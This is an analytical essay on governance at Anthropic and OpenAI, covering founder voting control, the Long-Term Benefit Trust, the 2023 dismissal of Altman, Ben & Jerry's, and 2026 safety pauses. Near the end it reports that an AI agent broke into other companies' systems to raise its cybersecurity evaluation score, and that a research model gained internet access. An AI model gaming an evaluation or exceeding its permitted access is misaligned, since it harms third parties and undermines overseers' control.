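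Many of these investors would accept unequal votes for a few years. In 2020 the Council asked Palantir, a data analysis company, to give all its common shares equal votes within seven years of listing (Borrus, *Council of Institutional Investors urges Palantir board to ensure voting rights*, 2020). Palantir planned to let its founders control up to 49.999999% of the votes. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compares Anthropic's plan to Palantir's, but Anthropic's founders got slightly more of the vote, 50.1%, with no end date.

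In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) make the best-known academic argument for a time limit. They accept that a founder may be the best person to lead a company when it goes public. But they argue that this advantage tends to fade as the business changes and other people learn to run it. The drawbacks of founder control also tend to grow, partly because founders often sell shares while keeping their votes.

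Founders also have little reason to give up control once it has become harmful. Suppose equal votes would make a company worth $1 billion more. A founder with a 5% stake would gain $50 million from the change but lose control of the company. A founder who values control at more than $50 million will refuse, even though shareholders as a whole would be better off.

Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore suggest that unequal voting rights expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them. At Anthropic, that vote would come in 2036 or 2041, while the Council's seven-year limit would end in 2033.

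### Who bears the cost of a bad decision

Bebchuk and Kastiel later argued in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) that the danger grows as the controller's stake shrinks. Suppose a decision costs a company $10 billion and gives its controllers a private benefit they value at $500 million. The benefit could be something other than money, such as the satisfaction of keeping a fellow founder in charge after he has become the wrong person for the job.

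| Controllers' stake | Their part of the $10 billion loss | Private benefit | Net result for the controllers | Loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $900 million | $500 million | Lose $400 million | $9.1 billion |
| 5% | $500 million | $500 million | Break even | $9.5 billion |
| 2% | $200 million | $500 million | Gain $300 million | $9.8 billion |

The controllers gain from the decision whenever their stake is smaller than the private benefit divided by the company's loss, which is 5% here. Selfish controllers would therefore reject the decision if they held a 9% stake but go ahead if they held 2%, even though everyone else would lose about 33 times what the controllers gained.

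These stakes are close to those of Anthropic's founders, who together own about 9.3% of the company and would own about 1.9% after giving away 80% of their shares. Giving away those shares would weaken their financial reason to avoid waste but leave them with just over half of the general vote. Shill (2023), in *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock*, calls this kind of gap between votes and ownership the dual-class "wedge".

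The founders also decide by majority, so a faction of four could approve something that benefits only its members. Four founders own about 5.3% today and would bear $530 million of the loss, which is barely more than the benefit. After the gifts, they would own about 1.1% and bear roughly $110 million.

At OpenAI, by contrast, the Foundation would bear $2.6 billion of the loss if it still held 26% of the business. But that money belongs to the charity, so its directors could make a decision that suited them personally without paying for any of it through the Foundation's stake.

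Shareholders can't count on the courts to stop such decisions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware’s Dual Class Dilemma* describes a deal that brought Uber a key hire from Google. Uber's directors failed to look into evidence that someone had stolen Google's technology, and Uber later fired the hire and gave Google $245 million in stock to settle the case. The article argues that courts rarely hold anyone accountable for this kind of waste, because Delaware law usually protects decisions made by a board with a disinterested and independent majority. At Anthropic, the trust's directors could supply that majority. If they approved a wasteful plan proposed by the founders, the plan would be harder to challenge.

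### Does a small stake also reduce the temptation?

A smaller stake also gives founders less to gain from putting profit before safety. Suppose Anthropic could gain $10 billion in value by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. Founders with 9% of the company would gain $900 million, or about $129 million each. With 2%, they would gain $200 million, or about $29 million each, which is not much to someone who still has billions. If the main worry is that leaders will put profit before the mission, a small stake is an advantage. The same reasoning is behind having trustees with no stake.

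The temptation may fall by less than these figures suggest, though. The founders own the pledged shares until they hand them over. Even afterward, founders who care about the charities that receive the shares will want the price to rise.

More importantly, the reply deals only with the temptation of money. Leaders may also want to keep their jobs, to be the first to build a historic technology, or to avoid admitting a mistake. Giving away shares doesn't weaken these motives, and it means leaders lose less money if acting on them hurts the company. For example, a founder who ignored a serious security weakness out of pride could harm both the public and the share price. A large stake would give that founder a reason to reconsider. If the founder's stake is small, the company has to rely more on the founder's character and on other people's power to intervene.

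Anthropic has a better safeguard here than most companies with dual-class shares, where the controller usually elects the whole board. Anthropic's founders elect only three of seven directors, so the other four could reject a wasteful acquisition or replace a failing chief executive. Class F lets the founders win shareholder votes, but the board makes most of the decisions in Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument.

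The founders would need the employees' help to overrule the trust, and whether employees would help depends partly on how the decision would affect the value of their shares. A decision that wasted $10 billion would lose them money, so they would have good reason not to support it. But if the trustees were holding back a model that would add $10 billion to the company's value, employees would have a financial reason to side with the founders. The employee vote is therefore a better check on waste than on putting profit before safety.

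Defenders can also point to the founders' tie rule, one of two limits on Class F. If no majority of the founders agrees, their votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. This is a real concession to the public, but it has no effect when four founders agree on something the public shareholders oppose.

The other limit is that Class F lapses once too few founders remain. This keeps it from lasting forever without them, but the founders largely control when it lapses. Under a fixed time limit, they would have to persuade outsiders that they still deserved the extra votes, even if all seven were still there. But a time limit would do less for safety than for investors, because if Anthropic is right that AI may soon become immensely powerful, the most important decisions could come well before 2033.

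The remaining argument is fairly strong as a complaint about shareholders' money, although Anthropic warned buyers before they paid $83 a share that they would have little say. It is narrower as an argument about the mission, because it applies mainly when the founders want something other than profit that would harm the public, and either the trust's directors fail to stop them or the employees help overrule the trust.

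### A mission that fits almost any decision

Leaders who release a powerful model early can say its medical uses will save lives, or that staying ahead of less careful rivals makes the world safer. If they delay the same model, they can say they may have prevented a disaster. Either choice could serve "the long-term benefit of humanity", the phrase in Anthropic's charter, and it may take decades to find out which one did. It would therefore be hard to prove that the leaders had betrayed the mission.

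Fried and Reiter contrast OpenAI's mission with that of the Hershey Trust, which controls the chocolate company Hershey to support a school. The trustees' only duty is to keep money flowing from the company to the school and its students. If they backed directors who gave up profits for some other cause, they would violate that duty, and the company's accounts would help to show it. OpenAI's mission is harder to check because there is no comparable record of how much humanity has benefited from ChatGPT.

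Even Anthropic's trustees have more than one goal. According to Fried and Reiter, the trust's purposes overlap with the three interests that the company's directors must balance, including shareholders' financial interests. A trustee who supported an early release because it would make money could therefore cite the trust's own purposes as justification.

A vague mission can also help leaders justify keeping power. KSL reports that Anthropic, in its October filing, describes its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may well be true today, but without a measure of how well they serve the mission, outsiders can't tell when it stops being true.

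The investment firm Variant, in *AI Governance*, suggests writing "a mission a court could measure". For example, a company could promise to release its most advanced models only after a named safety evaluation, or to keep a defined capability out of its products. Variant also wants overseers to have a right to block specific actions, because a board that only has to consult them can ignore their advice. Before the listing, Anthropic's trustees had a right only to advance notice when the company planned to transfer a powerful model. OpenAI's safety committee can block a release, but the agreement with California does not set a level of danger at which it must.

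Precise rules have problems too. A safety test written in 2023 could easily miss what models can do in 2026, and a company could pass it and then release something dangerous. A company can also abandon a rule it wrote for itself. Anthropic relaxed its safety policies in February 2026, which Fried and Reiter attribute to competition. A rule in the charter would be harder to drop, because neither the founders nor the trust's directors could normally change it alone.

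Defenders have a more direct answer, which is that overseers can replace directors without proving that anyone broke the mission. Anthropic's trustees can replace a director they think is careless about safety, and the OpenAI Foundation can do the same with directors of the business. A broad mission also lets willing overseers respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, though it gives reluctant ones an excuse to accept almost anything the leaders do. How much the vagueness matters therefore depends largely on how independent the overseers are.

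Outsiders who challenge the leaders have to prove their case. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general could effectively protect the public interest in the OpenAI Foundation's powers, because they may lack "the will, the means or the political clout". They cite the law professor Roberto Tallarita, who finds that state attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly. Anthropic's trust is legally noncharitable, so attorneys general do not supervise it as they supervise charities.

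## What happened when overseers defied investors

Directors charged with protecting a company's mission have twice openly defied the people whose money was at stake, at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023. Neither board got what it wanted. All but one of the OpenAI directors responsible lost their seats within days, and all of those at Ben & Jerry's were gone within five years.

### What OpenAI's directors held against Altman

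In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman; Greg Brockman, the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony in October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he got after a series of departures. At the request of the three outside directors, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it only to them, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned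 of them.

Much of the evidence was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo also claimed that Altman's previous employer, the startup investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not check it. He suggested people the directors might interview, but he recalled no discussion of interviewing them.

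In October 2023, Toner co-published a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety at OpenAI's expense. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), she said Altman then lied to other directors to try to force her off the board. Sutskever also disliked the paper and at one point supported removing her. Toner's other complaints included inaccurate information from Altman about OpenAI's safety processes, according to Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*.

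Altman disputes the charge of dishonesty. He testified in 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported.

### Four days in November

At noon on 17 November, the board, without Brockman, told Altman on a video call that it was dismissing him as chief executive and director. It also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company. In public, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no examples. It made Murati interim chief executive.

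Microsoft got a few minutes' notice of Altman's removal, though by Fried and Reiter's account it held 49% of the business and had committed up to $13 billion. It publicly promised to work with the new leaders while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, another investor, also campaigned for his return.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this could not be consistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was such a case.

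That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it and were excited, but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. He recalled that the other directors supported the idea much more than he did. Toner disputes this and denies arranging the call, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

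On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, although she had supplied most of the evidence against Altman. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he wanted to save the company from destruction, Fortune (2026) reported.

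Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because employees wouldn't each have to find another job; they could move together to a company that already had rights to OpenAI's technology. The pending share sale also gave many of them a financial reason to want Altman back. Toner said that staff heard of only two options, Altman's return or the company's destruction, and that the sale made the second especially alarming, according to Quartz. McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup", Piedmont Exedra reported.

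The directors gave in on 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman got his board seat back the following March.

Sutskever left the company in 2024, and Murati left later. Both founded AI companies. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

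### The review and the trial

In December 2023 OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024:

- The directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.
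- They had the authority to dismiss him, and their public statement gave their reasons accurately.
- They acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.
- They did not expect to destabilize the company.
- Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI never released the full report. The directors who supervised the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so they had little reason to embarrass him. But Taylor also told reporters that WilmerHale had found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

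Trust and safety are less distinct than the summary suggests. A part-time board learns about safety mostly from the chief executive, so it can't oversee safety if it doesn't believe him. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about what Altman was telling them, at a time when she expected the stakes for safety to rise. They may have thought they were protecting the mission even if they had no particular dangerous product in mind.

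Much of this testimony comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for private gain. According to RTÉ, he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit about $150 billion and the court to remove both men from their posts. Murati supported part of the old board's case when she testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

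Sutskever's evidence deserves some weight because it went against his own interests. He estimated that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, yet he stood by his view that dismissing Altman had been appropriate at the time. He also called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced, and said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

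Musk lost his suit against OpenAI on 18 May, when a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and nobody had asked it whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

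### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli license

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to share power with a board it did not control. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. They were responsible for the company's social mission and could block uses of the Ben & Jerry's trademark that they reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

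Unilever and the independent directors kept their disagreements private for two decades. The directors say Unilever dropped a 2008 plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after they objected that the closure would devastate the local economy. If so, they stopped a business decision on social grounds and kept their seats.

The arrangement ended over a dispute about Israel. Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream there under license since the 1980s, including in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license because sales in that territory were inconsistent with its values. The independent directors, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, had decided this over Unilever's objections. Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so Fried and Reiter think stopping those sales would have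 meant leaving Israel altogether.

The directors could not even control the announcement. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors told NBC News that the statement did not reflect their position.

Unilever took most of the blame. More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. Gioino reports that seven states together sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings from their pension funds. Zinger sued. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who was buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement that September.

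Unilever had already bypassed the directors in June 2022, when it settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to the business in Israel and the disputed territory. He no longer needed a license that the directors could refuse to renew, and he could sell the ice cream indefinitely under its Hebrew and Arabic names, though not its English one.

The directors sued Unilever and won some concessions in a December 2022 settlement. Unilever promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective and to pay $5 million over two years to humanitarian and human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. But Unilever rejected her choices. An arbitrator found the first rejection reasonable, and the directors sued again in November 2024.

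In December 2025 Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the new rules. Fried had told Gioino that they "couldn't easily be removed". That was true for more than four years, but unless the challenge succeeds, a determined owner will have managed to remove them.

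### Fried and Reiter's case for an investor override

Fried and Reiter share the usual worry that mission guardians will do too little, but they are more interested in the danger that guardians who answer to nobody will do too much and harm both the investors and the mission. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk".

Both cases roughly fit that description. The Ben & Jerry's directors cost Unilever money and left Zinger with a stronger right to sell in Israel. OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the value of their investors' holdings, and most of them lost their seats while Altman remained CEO. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may also have become less safe, because researchers who cared about safety left.

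They therefore favor an investor override like the one Anthropic had before its listing. Guardians could still push a company toward its mission, but a large majority of investors could dismiss them if they went too far. The authors expect the override to work mainly as a deterrent, but acknowledge the drawback that guardians who fear dismissal are more likely to do too little.

Their evidence is thin, as they partly acknowledge. Two of their three companies had public crises, but Ben & Jerry's had gone about 21 years without one. Boards elected by investors also start ruinous fights, and nobody has compared how often each kind of board does so. The paper discloses that Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

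The harm to investors is uncertain too. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, and Gioino puts the drop over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and the news report cited for the initial drop linked it to rising commodity prices. The state pension funds sold less than 1% of a company worth about $150 billion, too little to explain such a drop by itself. Jope's departure also had other possible causes, as Reuters connected it with Peltz's arrival and a failed attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK.

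OpenAI's investors faced a serious danger, but it passed. Employees went ahead with their share sale a few months later, and by October 2025 the company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft might even have gained from a collapse, because it would have hired most of the staff.

The directors' motives matter more than Fried and Reiter allow. They argue that investors and the mission both suffered, whatever those motives were. But if WilmerHale was right, OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive because they no longer trusted him, not because they chose safety over profit. Directors elected by investors sometimes do the same, though OpenAI's board handled it badly. The 2023 dismissal would then be weaker evidence that it is dangerous to let overseers put a mission first.

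The effect on safety is also hard to establish. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, so he might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter argue that Ben & Jerry's directors went beyond their mission, which the company's articles describe as "nonpartisan". But the articles also refer to eliminating injustice in "international communities", so the directors had some basis for their view.

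An investor override also seems unlikely to have improved either outcome. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, so an override would have let it dismiss the directors whenever it liked, including over the Waterbury factory. An override leaves guardians with real power only where many investors must agree to use it.

OpenAI did have several investors, but they got Altman back in four days without an override. Microsoft and others were pressing for his return by the day after his dismissal, although the board had barely explained its decision. This counts against Fried and Reiter's expectation that investors would use an override mostly against unreasonable guardians, because investors who don't know why the guardians acted can't judge whether the guardians were being reasonable.

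A written override would still have one advantage over a staff revolt, because directors could read it in advance and negotiate with investors before acting. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about Altman's firing, so the prospect of the revolt that reversed it could not deter the board.

### Legal power without staff, money or an explanation

Another reading of Altman's 2023 dismissal is that the board had too little power. Stokel-Walker concludes from the episode that the bodies meant to oversee AI companies may be weaker than they appear. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they needed employees to keep working and investors to keep funding the company, and they needed a public explanation that both groups would accept.

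The same weakness shows at Ben & Jerry's, where the directors had less legal power to begin with.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Ben & Jerry's, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | The directors could dismiss the chief executive | The directors could block some uses of the brand |
| Staff | About 91% threatened to leave | Employees reported to a chief executive chosen by Unilever |
| Money | The business relied on Microsoft and other investors | Unilever controlled the finances |
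| Public explanation | One vague charge, with no examples | Two conflicting statements |

WilmerHale's criticisms suggest that OpenAI's directors could have questioned the witnesses Sutskever named, heard Altman's answer and prepared a detailed account to publish when they dismissed him. They could also have found a permanent successor first. Instead, the company's chief executive changed from Altman to Murati to Shear and back to Altman in four days.

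But Toner said the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. A full inquiry would have meant interviewing executives who worked for him, and one of them might have warned him.

Better preparation might not have been enough. Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anyone, and both signed the letter. If they preferred Altman's return to the company's collapse, a good public explanation would probably not have persuaded hundreds of employees with a share sale at stake. It could have changed some minds and perhaps given the directors time to negotiate, but Microsoft's offer would still have stood.

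Fried and Reiter accept part of this reading. They expect OpenAI's present directors to be cautious about holding back the company's research, partly because engineers could take abandoned projects elsewhere. The disagreement is over whether investors should be able to remove the guardians. Such an override makes sense if the guardians have too much power, but if employees and investors can already defeat them in four days, it gives their opponents a second way to do so.

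### What this means for a trust with an employee vote

Since Anthropic's listing, the founders and employees together have been able to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, while outside investors have not. On Fried and Reiter's reasoning, this gives investors some protection, because founders and employees own shares and would lose money if the trustees wrecked the company. But if the founders and trustees agreed on something ruinous, outside investors could not overrule them.

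If the trouble in 2023 was that overseers lacked support, the employee vote is more worrying, because it gives Anthropic's employees a legal form of the power that OpenAI's staff used to defeat their board. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to quit, which worked only because another company offered to hire them, whereas Anthropic's employees could help overrule the trust and keep their jobs. The OpenAI letter had about 91% support, which would exceed even the 85% that Anthropic's old investor override reportedly required.

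The vote could also protect the trustees, because employees who agreed with them could refuse to join the founders. In 2023, OpenAI employees who supported their board could decline to sign the letter, but that would not keep the company from collapsing if enough of their colleagues left.

Trustees who planned to replace Anthropic's chief executive would therefore have to win over the staff, and they would face the same problem as OpenAI's directors. If they made their case early, the founders would hear of it and could organize against them, but if they waited, employees would hear the founders' version no later than the trustees' own. The trustees could reduce the risk by gathering first-hand evidence and writing a full explanation before they acted, then publishing the explanation with the decision.

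Anthropic's employees would also have less financial reason to want a quick settlement. OpenAI's staff feared losing the share sale and had no other easy way to sell their shares. Anthropic's employees can sell on Nasdaq as their lock-ups end, so a dismissal could lower the price they get but would not stop them from selling.

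## Whether the structures have changed what the companies do

A company may give up money for safety because its leaders are cautious, rather than because of its structure. Dario Amodei was cautious long before the Long-Term Benefit Trust existed. Before GPT-3's training began, his safety team at OpenAI feared that the model might reach AGI, and this delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment for months, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information.

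A sacrifice that leaders chose is evidence of their values. Showing that the structure works requires a case in which overseers overruled the leaders. If a safety team asks for a month's delay and the chief executive agrees, the delay would probably have happened under any board. The structure makes the difference when he refuses and the directors order the delay anyway.

This test misses some influence, because leaders who expect the trustees to object may drop a plan before anyone else hears of it. It also doesn't measure whether the structure shields cautious leaders from investors, a large part of what its defenders claim. Testing that would require a case in which investors wanted to stop the leaders but lacked the votes.

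### The prediction of amoral drift

Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. One cause is fear of a takeover. Another, which applies even when no takeover is likely, is directors' belief that the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts the same result at Anthropic and OpenAI but attributes it to the employees and suppliers who hold shares. Employees on a plain salary have reasons to want a stable employer, because they could lose their jobs in a disaster and would gain little from a triumph. Employees whose shares could be worth millions have much more to gain from a risky success, and so does a supplier that takes shares as part of its payment. The company can't easily replace either group, so taking away investors' votes doesn't remove this pressure.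 Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

According to the chapter, it is also probable that no one would discipline trustees who gave in. Anthropic's lawyers say that only the company and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can sue to enforce the trust. They might sue trustees who cost them money, but are unlikely to sue over a dangerous plan that was profitable.

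If the prediction is right, commitments should weaken when they become expensive, and the overseers should let it happen.

In July 2026, however, staff at several AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for companies to slow down together. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter on pacing. Many of these people own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. But a joint slowdown would hurt their own employer much less than slowing down alone, so the petition does not show what they would do if only their own shares were at risk.

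The chapter suggests paying staff partly in shares whose number depends on the company's safety results, which a body like the trust would judge. But such awards usually pay out after about three years, and some of the dangers could take longer to appear.

### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic's best-known sacrifice came in 2026, when it asked the US Department of Defense to promise in writing not to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department refused and threatened to list Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic held to its terms and lost a $200 million contract, according to 虎嗅网's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026).

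Anthropic could afford to lose the $200 million contract, which equaled roughly eight days' revenue at its late-2025 rate of about $9 billion a year. The threatened listing was more serious because it could have driven away other customers that work for the government.

All the public evidence suggests that Amodei made this decision. Investors complained to The Information that he would not listen even to experienced technology executives, and gave the clash with the Pentagon as an example. One of them called him more of a religious leader than a CEO. Nobody has described trustees pushing him to refuse when he didn't want to, so the case doesn't show that the trustees constrain him.

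It gives the defenders some support, because investors disliked what he was doing and he did it anyway. But that support is limited, because although investors complained to a reporter, there is no sign that they tried to remove him. An ordinary founder with a majority of the votes could have ignored them just as easily.

### Mythos and the other costly choices

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of nine ways Anthropic seemed to be acting against its stated beliefs. Amodei answered with a list of costly things the company had done for safety that year. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through both lists.

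Amodei's list includes supporting California's AI safety law SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, putting strict biological safeguards on Anthropic's models, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and delaying its model Mythos, which at first had only a limited release. The largest item by dollar value is the stock Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund, roughly 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at $83 a share. But Anthropic still decides how to use the shares, so it has not yet given that sum away.

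Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, but thinks that in several cases Anthropic had to make them for other legitimate reasons, which the public couldn't always see. If so, some of the choices may be weaker evidence of the leaders' values than Amodei suggests.

The trustees had a better opportunity to influence the release of Mythos than any other item on the list. Before Anthropic releases a model, they receive reports on its dangerous capabilities and safeguards, which they could have used to argue for a narrower release. That would be a real contribution, but it would pass the test only if the leaders had wanted to release the model more widely. Amodei presents the delay as one of Anthropic's own good decisions, which suggests that he and the trustees agreed.

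### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In February 2026, the third version of the policy dropped Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop, whatever rivals did, if it could not give enough assurance that the risks were under control.

Calvin also objects to a second document, the "frontier compliance framework", which he says is weaker and has no binding rules for models that Anthropic uses only internally. This gap matters more as AI does more of the research. According to Calvin's list, Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, so a badly flawed model could do harm well before the company considers releasing it.

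Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) makes a stronger case. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when a careful company develops it quickly, and a 60% chance when someone else does, then a careful company that stops alone makes a good outcome less likely. The argument is sound if the numbers are roughly right, but they are the commenter's own, and a company's leaders will always be tempted to believe that theirs is the careful company.

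Anthropic consults the trustees on changes to this policy, and the board approves them. By loops' count, the trust had chosen at most three of the six directors in February. Those directors could at best have forced a tie, and they either accepted the change or failed to stop it.

If they accepted it because the argument about rivals convinced them, they may have served the mission well. But the promise was the clearest limit Anthropic had put on itself, and Anthropic dropped it as competition made it harder to keep, which is what amoral drift predicts. Anthropic has not restored the promise, even though the trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April, when Vas Narasimhan joined. In its October filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic told investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed. It would be hard for Anthropic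 to tell investors this while also promising to stop.

### The training delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

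*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety and security projects. If a three-month delay costs about $5 billion in revenue, as in the earlier example, a six-week delay would cost about $2.3 billion. The real figure could be much lower, because the company can use its staff and computers for other work in the meantime.

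Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been ready to move on to later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Even a sincere delay may not achieve much, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

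It is unclear whether the directors insisted on the delay, approved it or only heard about it. Amodei writes that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard, and doesn't mention the board or the trust in that passage. The board still had an empty seat in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. If that was the seat that loops had counted as the trust's, the trust's appointees still made up only half of the board.

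The delay also came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to slow down alone. It still slowed down alone for a time, but that was its leaders' choice, and they can choose differently next time. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that occasional decisions to slow down were not enough.

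In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This leaves open what would happen if the trustees believed it and the founders did not. The trustees would have to act through the four directors they elect, and 凤凰网 reports a limit on their power over one "designated" seat. If the trust picks a new person for that seat, or removes its holder without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the employees. To take control of the board against the founders' wishes, the trustees might therefore have to persuade employees to support stopping the work that makes their shares valuable.

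### OpenAI's pauses and its safety committee

OpenAI lost nothing by removing the word "safely" from its mission statement, and the removal may have changed little in practice, as Fried argued. It was still a small failure of oversight, because the mission belonged to the nonprofit and its directors could have kept the word.

The training pauses of 2026 were more substantial. In July, Altman said that a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. An AI agent trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable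 models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

The breach and the September incident gave OpenAI ordinary business reasons to stop. A company whose systems have broken into other people's computers has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers, whatever its mission. Altman says the breach forced the July pause. None of this shows whether the Foundation's safety committee demanded anything that managers were unwilling to do.

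The committee's earlier record is more promising. Kolter says it twice formally asked for models to be delayed, which suggests that managers had planned to go ahead sooner. This is the closest either company has come to having a body that guards its mission slow down its leaders.

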